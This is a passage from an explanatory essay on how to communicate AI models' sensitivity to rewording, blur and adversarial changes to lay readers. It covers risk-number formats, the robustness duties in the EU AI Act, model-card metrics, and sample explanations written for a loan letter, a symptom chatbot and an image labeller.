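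Even then, people would see only whether the answers change, not which one is right. Experience with a model does not necessarily teach them that. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people's reliance on a language model was already 83% on the first trial. Without finding out which answers were correct, they did not significantly adjust their reliance to the model's real ability. A public demonstration could therefore start with questions whose answers people can check, including some that the model gets wrong however they are worded.

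## What should a plain-language account say?

Most people will learn about a model's sensitivity from a sentence or two in a news article, a help page or a lender's letter, rather than from a demonstration. To be useful, those sentences have to cover what could change the result, how often that happens and what the reader can do about it. Popular explanations usually include only the first point.

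### Popular explanations and their faults

The best-known example is a picture of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after a faint change. Random noise of the same strength usually leaves the label unchanged, but a reader could conclude that any graininess would fool the network, because the added pattern looks like television static. A third picture would help, showing the panda with random noise and still labelled "panda". A deliberate search for changes, however, can fool an ordinary network on practically every picture, so the example does not exaggerate their effect.

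The "butterfly effect" comes from the study of weather, where almost any small disturbance eventually grows large enough to ruin a long-range forecast. In an image classifier, by contrast, almost all small disturbances leave the label unchanged. Most of the mild everyday changes that Saxena and colleagues tested also did little harm. The butterfly effect is a better comparison for a chatbot's written answer. A language model chooses each token based on those it has already produced, so one different token can alter everything that follows, as in the 80 versions of the text about Richard Feynman. But two texts can differ in wording and still give the same advice.

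The explanation "It does not see as we do" is closer to the truth, because networks do rely on faint patterns that people ignore. But it applies equally to photographs the network labels correctly and those it gets wrong, so it doesn't help readers judge when to worry.

Published primers have a similar gap. TDWI's *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), an explainer from an education company for data professionals, says that "small changes to inputs can produce large changes in model behavior". That is correct, but "can" covers both a typing error that changes a few answers in a hundred and a deliberate search that succeeds every time.

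*Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is about attacks. In its summary, Lohn calls the vulnerabilities of machine learning systems "pervasive" and easy to exploit. Practically every network with ordinary training has these vulnerabilities, but a reader could easily take "pervasive" to mean that failures are common in everyday use. The primer's advice, to add redundant components and let people intervene, would also help against blur and bad weather. Fatima's *Safeguarding AI*, a primer for policymakers from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, also presents the subject as a matter of malicious attacks.

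Someone with a refused loan or a headache has no attacker to fear, so *Hacking AI* and *Safeguarding AI* are a poor guide for that person, even if both are accurate about security. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that even for companies, many such threats do not justify the cost of a robust model, because an attack is unlikely or because protections outside the model work better. A plain account could likewise start with whether anyone would gain from causing an error and could alter the input, as a spammer can with a spam filter.

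### Why "may change" needs a number

People interpret words such as "unlikely" in very different ways. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found in an experiment with 1,202 people that numbers, with or without words, conveyed the intended probability better than words alone. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* found that people who received only words thought the risks were higher, and estimated them less accurately, than people who also received numbers. The difference was largest for small risks. Telling readers that "the answer may sometimes change" could therefore make a rare change sound common.

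A common recommendation is to use natural frequencies. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article about explaining the risk of broken bones, applies the term to any statement of the form "X out of 100 people like you" and describes them as consistently easier to understand than percentages. By that definition, "of 100 rewordings, the answer changed in 8" is a natural frequency. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) calls this form a simple frequency and keeps "natural frequency" for linked events, such as having a disease and testing positive for it, where the numbers all come from one group of people.

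The distinction matters because the evidence is better for linked events. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. After a rewording, 60 of the 200 wrong answers change, and so do 80 of the 800 right ones. So 60 of the 140 answers that changed had been wrong, compared with 140 of the 860 that stayed the same. A change is a good reason to check an answer, but an answer that stays the same may still be wrong. The same facts in percentages (20% of answers are wrong, 30% of those change, 10% of the right ones change) leave the reader to do the arithmetic. Experts also make mistakes with percentages. Trevena and colleagues' percentage version of a cancer example gives 30 people in 10,000 as .003% instead of 0.3%.

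*Risk literacy assessment of general practitioners and medical students* cites an average benefit of 0.69 standard deviations from natural frequencies, in the context of screening tests. But natural frequencies don't help everywhere, as *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?* found with a problem about internet security. On one question, 26.3% of people answered correctly with natural frequencies and 23.3% with percentages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the harder question, about 14.5% were right with either format.

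The evidence for writing a single probability as "8 in 100" rather than "8%" is weak. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, reviewed 99 articles on how people read, remember and use single probabilities, and rated most of the evidence weak or insufficient. One of the more credible studies found that people picked out percentages more easily than frequencies in a table of drug facts. Two others, on identifying or remembering the numbers, had conflicting results. Trevena and colleagues accept either format and see no advantage in giving both, but they advise against figures such as "1 in 13" because people find them harder to understand and think the risk is greater.

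### Eight per cent of what?

Trevena and colleagues put more weight on stating what the number is a share of. Their example is a doctor who tells patients that an antidepressant carries a 30 to 50% chance of sexual problems. The doctor means that 30 to 50% of patients will have problems, but some patients expect problems in 30 to 50% of their own sexual encounters.

"An 8% chance that the answer changes" has the same defect, since it could mean 8% of users, of questions or of rewordings. The choice of what to count can change the figure a lot. In Hua and colleagues' results, 27 in 100 questions had mixed results across all 12 templates, but a single switch of template changed the result only about 5 to 15 times in 100. Both figures are true, so a company could report whichever suited it.

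A complete statement would also include run-to-run variation: "Of 100 questions, the advice changed in 8 when we reworded the question and in 5 when we repeated it word for word." Without the second number, a reader would blame the wording for all eight changes. Both numbers are out of 100, which makes them easier to compare. A hundred questions are too few for a precise figure, because 8 changes are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15%. More questions would narrow that range, and the result could still be rounded to a whole number out of 100. A large study in Ancker and colleagues' review found that people remember whole percentages best and forget more with each added decimal place.

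Ancker and colleagues report in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* that people judge a risk differently when the same number describes a gain instead of a loss, or comes with an anecdote. The wording "changed in 8 and stayed the same in 92" states both outcomes. The panda and the two headache messages are anecdotes, so putting either beside a small number may make the risk feel larger than the number alone would.

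Some people will not understand even a well-chosen format. In *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients*, 61 to 65% of patients understood frequencies with small denominators, such as 1/5, and 36% understood those with large ones. None of these experiments used a statement about a model's robustness. It is reasonable to extrapolate their results to statements about reworded inputs or blurred photographs, but a company should test its own sentence on the people who will read it.

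### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires some of this information for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness and some that form part of medical devices. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply instructions to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 15, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, requires the provider to state in them the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page also requires the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect. The provider must also include any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect these levels, presumably including blur on a camera lens.

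Robustness has a narrower meaning in the EU AI Act than in research. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that it covers unintentional errors and faults, while deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples, come under cybersecurity. A high robustness figure in a system's instructions therefore doesn't imply high robust accuracy, and the system might still fail when someone deliberately searches for inputs that cause errors.

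The Act sets no minimum figure. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks, which Nolte and colleagues read as a slightly weaker requirement, since a provider has less control over attackers. They also note that engineers often measure robustness as the gap between accuracy on ordinary and altered inputs, so the choice of accuracy measure can make a model look more robust. That gap can be close to zero even when many individual answers change, as Gemma-2's results showed. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, sets out further open questions about both articles. The technical standards that should answer some of them are late.

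Partly because of that delay, the EU postponed these duties in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies Articles 13 and 15 from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could therefore keep using an old scoring model without these instructions.

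Article 13 also doesn't require anyone to pass the information on to the people a decision affects. A refused applicant would have to rely on data protection law instead, as CK did in Austria. A general chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system, and the Act has separate rules for the general-purpose model behind it.

### What model and system cards could report

Developers often publish a model card with a new model, describing its training, test results and limits. A system card does the same for a whole product, including its safeguards. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) wrote in *POSIX* that the cards and announcements of the most widely used language models often contained no analysis of prompt sensitivity. Developers may have changed their practice since then.

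Chatterjee and colleagues proposed an index that a card could include. Take two wordings of a question and the model's answer to each. For each answer, calculate

|log-probability under its own wording − log-probability under the other wording| ÷ number of tokens in the answer

and average the results. Suppose a ten-token answer has a log-probability of −5 under its own wording and −7 under the other, which gives 0.2. If the second answer gives 0.1, the index for this pair is 0.15. With more wordings, the average covers every pair.

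The index detects instability that accuracy doesn't measure, such as when a model gives a different wrong answer to each wording. No single kind of rewording is always the most disruptive. For the basic version of Llama 3 8B, changing the template of multiple-choice questions gave an index of 1.11, while paraphrasing them gave 0.11. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing had the larger effect, at 0.25 compared with 0.15 for changing the template.

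Most members of the public won't know what an index of 0.11 means. The index can also be above zero when the answer never changes, because it responds to shifts in probability. A card that serves both audiences would give engineers the index and everyone else a count of changed answers. Alongside the count, it would give the number of questions, the kinds of rewording and the result of repeating the same wording.

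### Three sample explanations

The first sample is a letter to applicant A, whom the invented lender refused.

> Your score was just below our limit for approval. If your income had been 250 euros higher, or your debt 167 euros lower, we would have approved the loan. We also tried 100 combinations of up to 2,000 euros more income and up to 2,000 euros less debt, and 99 of them led to approval. Please check that the income and debt we recorded are right, and ask us to correct any mistake. We may change our rules before you apply again, so we cannot promise approval.

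The evidence for including a counterfactual is modest, since Warren and colleagues found only a small gain in people's predictions and none in their use of amounts. Giving two options and warning about new rules are both judgements. The two options are meant to stop the lender from steering the applicant towards one, and the warning is needed because an applicant could misread "99 of 100" as the chance of getting the loan. If no realistic change would help, as with Applicant C, the lender should say so in the letter.

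The second could appear above the text box of a chatbot when someone asks about symptoms.

> If your symptoms are severe or getting worse quickly, get urgent medical help now, whatever this chatbot answers. Its advice can change with your wording. In a test of four older models, a more emotional tone changed the advice about staying at home in about 13 more cases out of 100 than sending the same message again did. Typing errors changed it in about 7 more. Say when each symptom began, where it is and how bad it is. The chatbot can give the same wrong answer several times, so ask a doctor or nurse if you are worried.

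The figures come from Gourabathina and colleagues' 2025 study, and a company should replace them with results for its own model. "13 more cases than repeating the same message" is clumsy, but a plain "13 in 100" would hide the changes that happen by chance. It is unknown whether readers would follow the longer version. The request for details is included because Bean and colleagues saw incomplete descriptions, but their trial did not test whether such a request improves decisions. Putting the urgent advice first is a safety judgement unrelated to wording.

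The third is for someone who operates a system that labels photographs. Its first two figures are invented.

> This system labelled 95 of 100 clear test photographs correctly, but only 87 when the same photographs were slightly blurred, so it helps to clean the lens and retake blurred pictures. Someone who deliberately alters the image files could make it mislabel nearly all of them with changes you cannot see, so it is safer to accept files only from cameras and senders you know. The system can give a wrong label a high confidence score. If an error could harm someone, you should label the picture yourself before you look at the system's answer.

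The best-supported choice in the three samples is separating blur from deliberate changes, because experiments on many networks have found a large difference between the two. "Nearly all" is right for an ordinarily trained network, but an adversarially trained one would need its own figure. Restricting where the files come from is a judgement, and it would not stop somebody from putting a misleading sticker in front of the camera. The last instruction draws on the heartbeat study, in which participants often accepted the network's errors, but that study did not test whether deciding first would have protected them.
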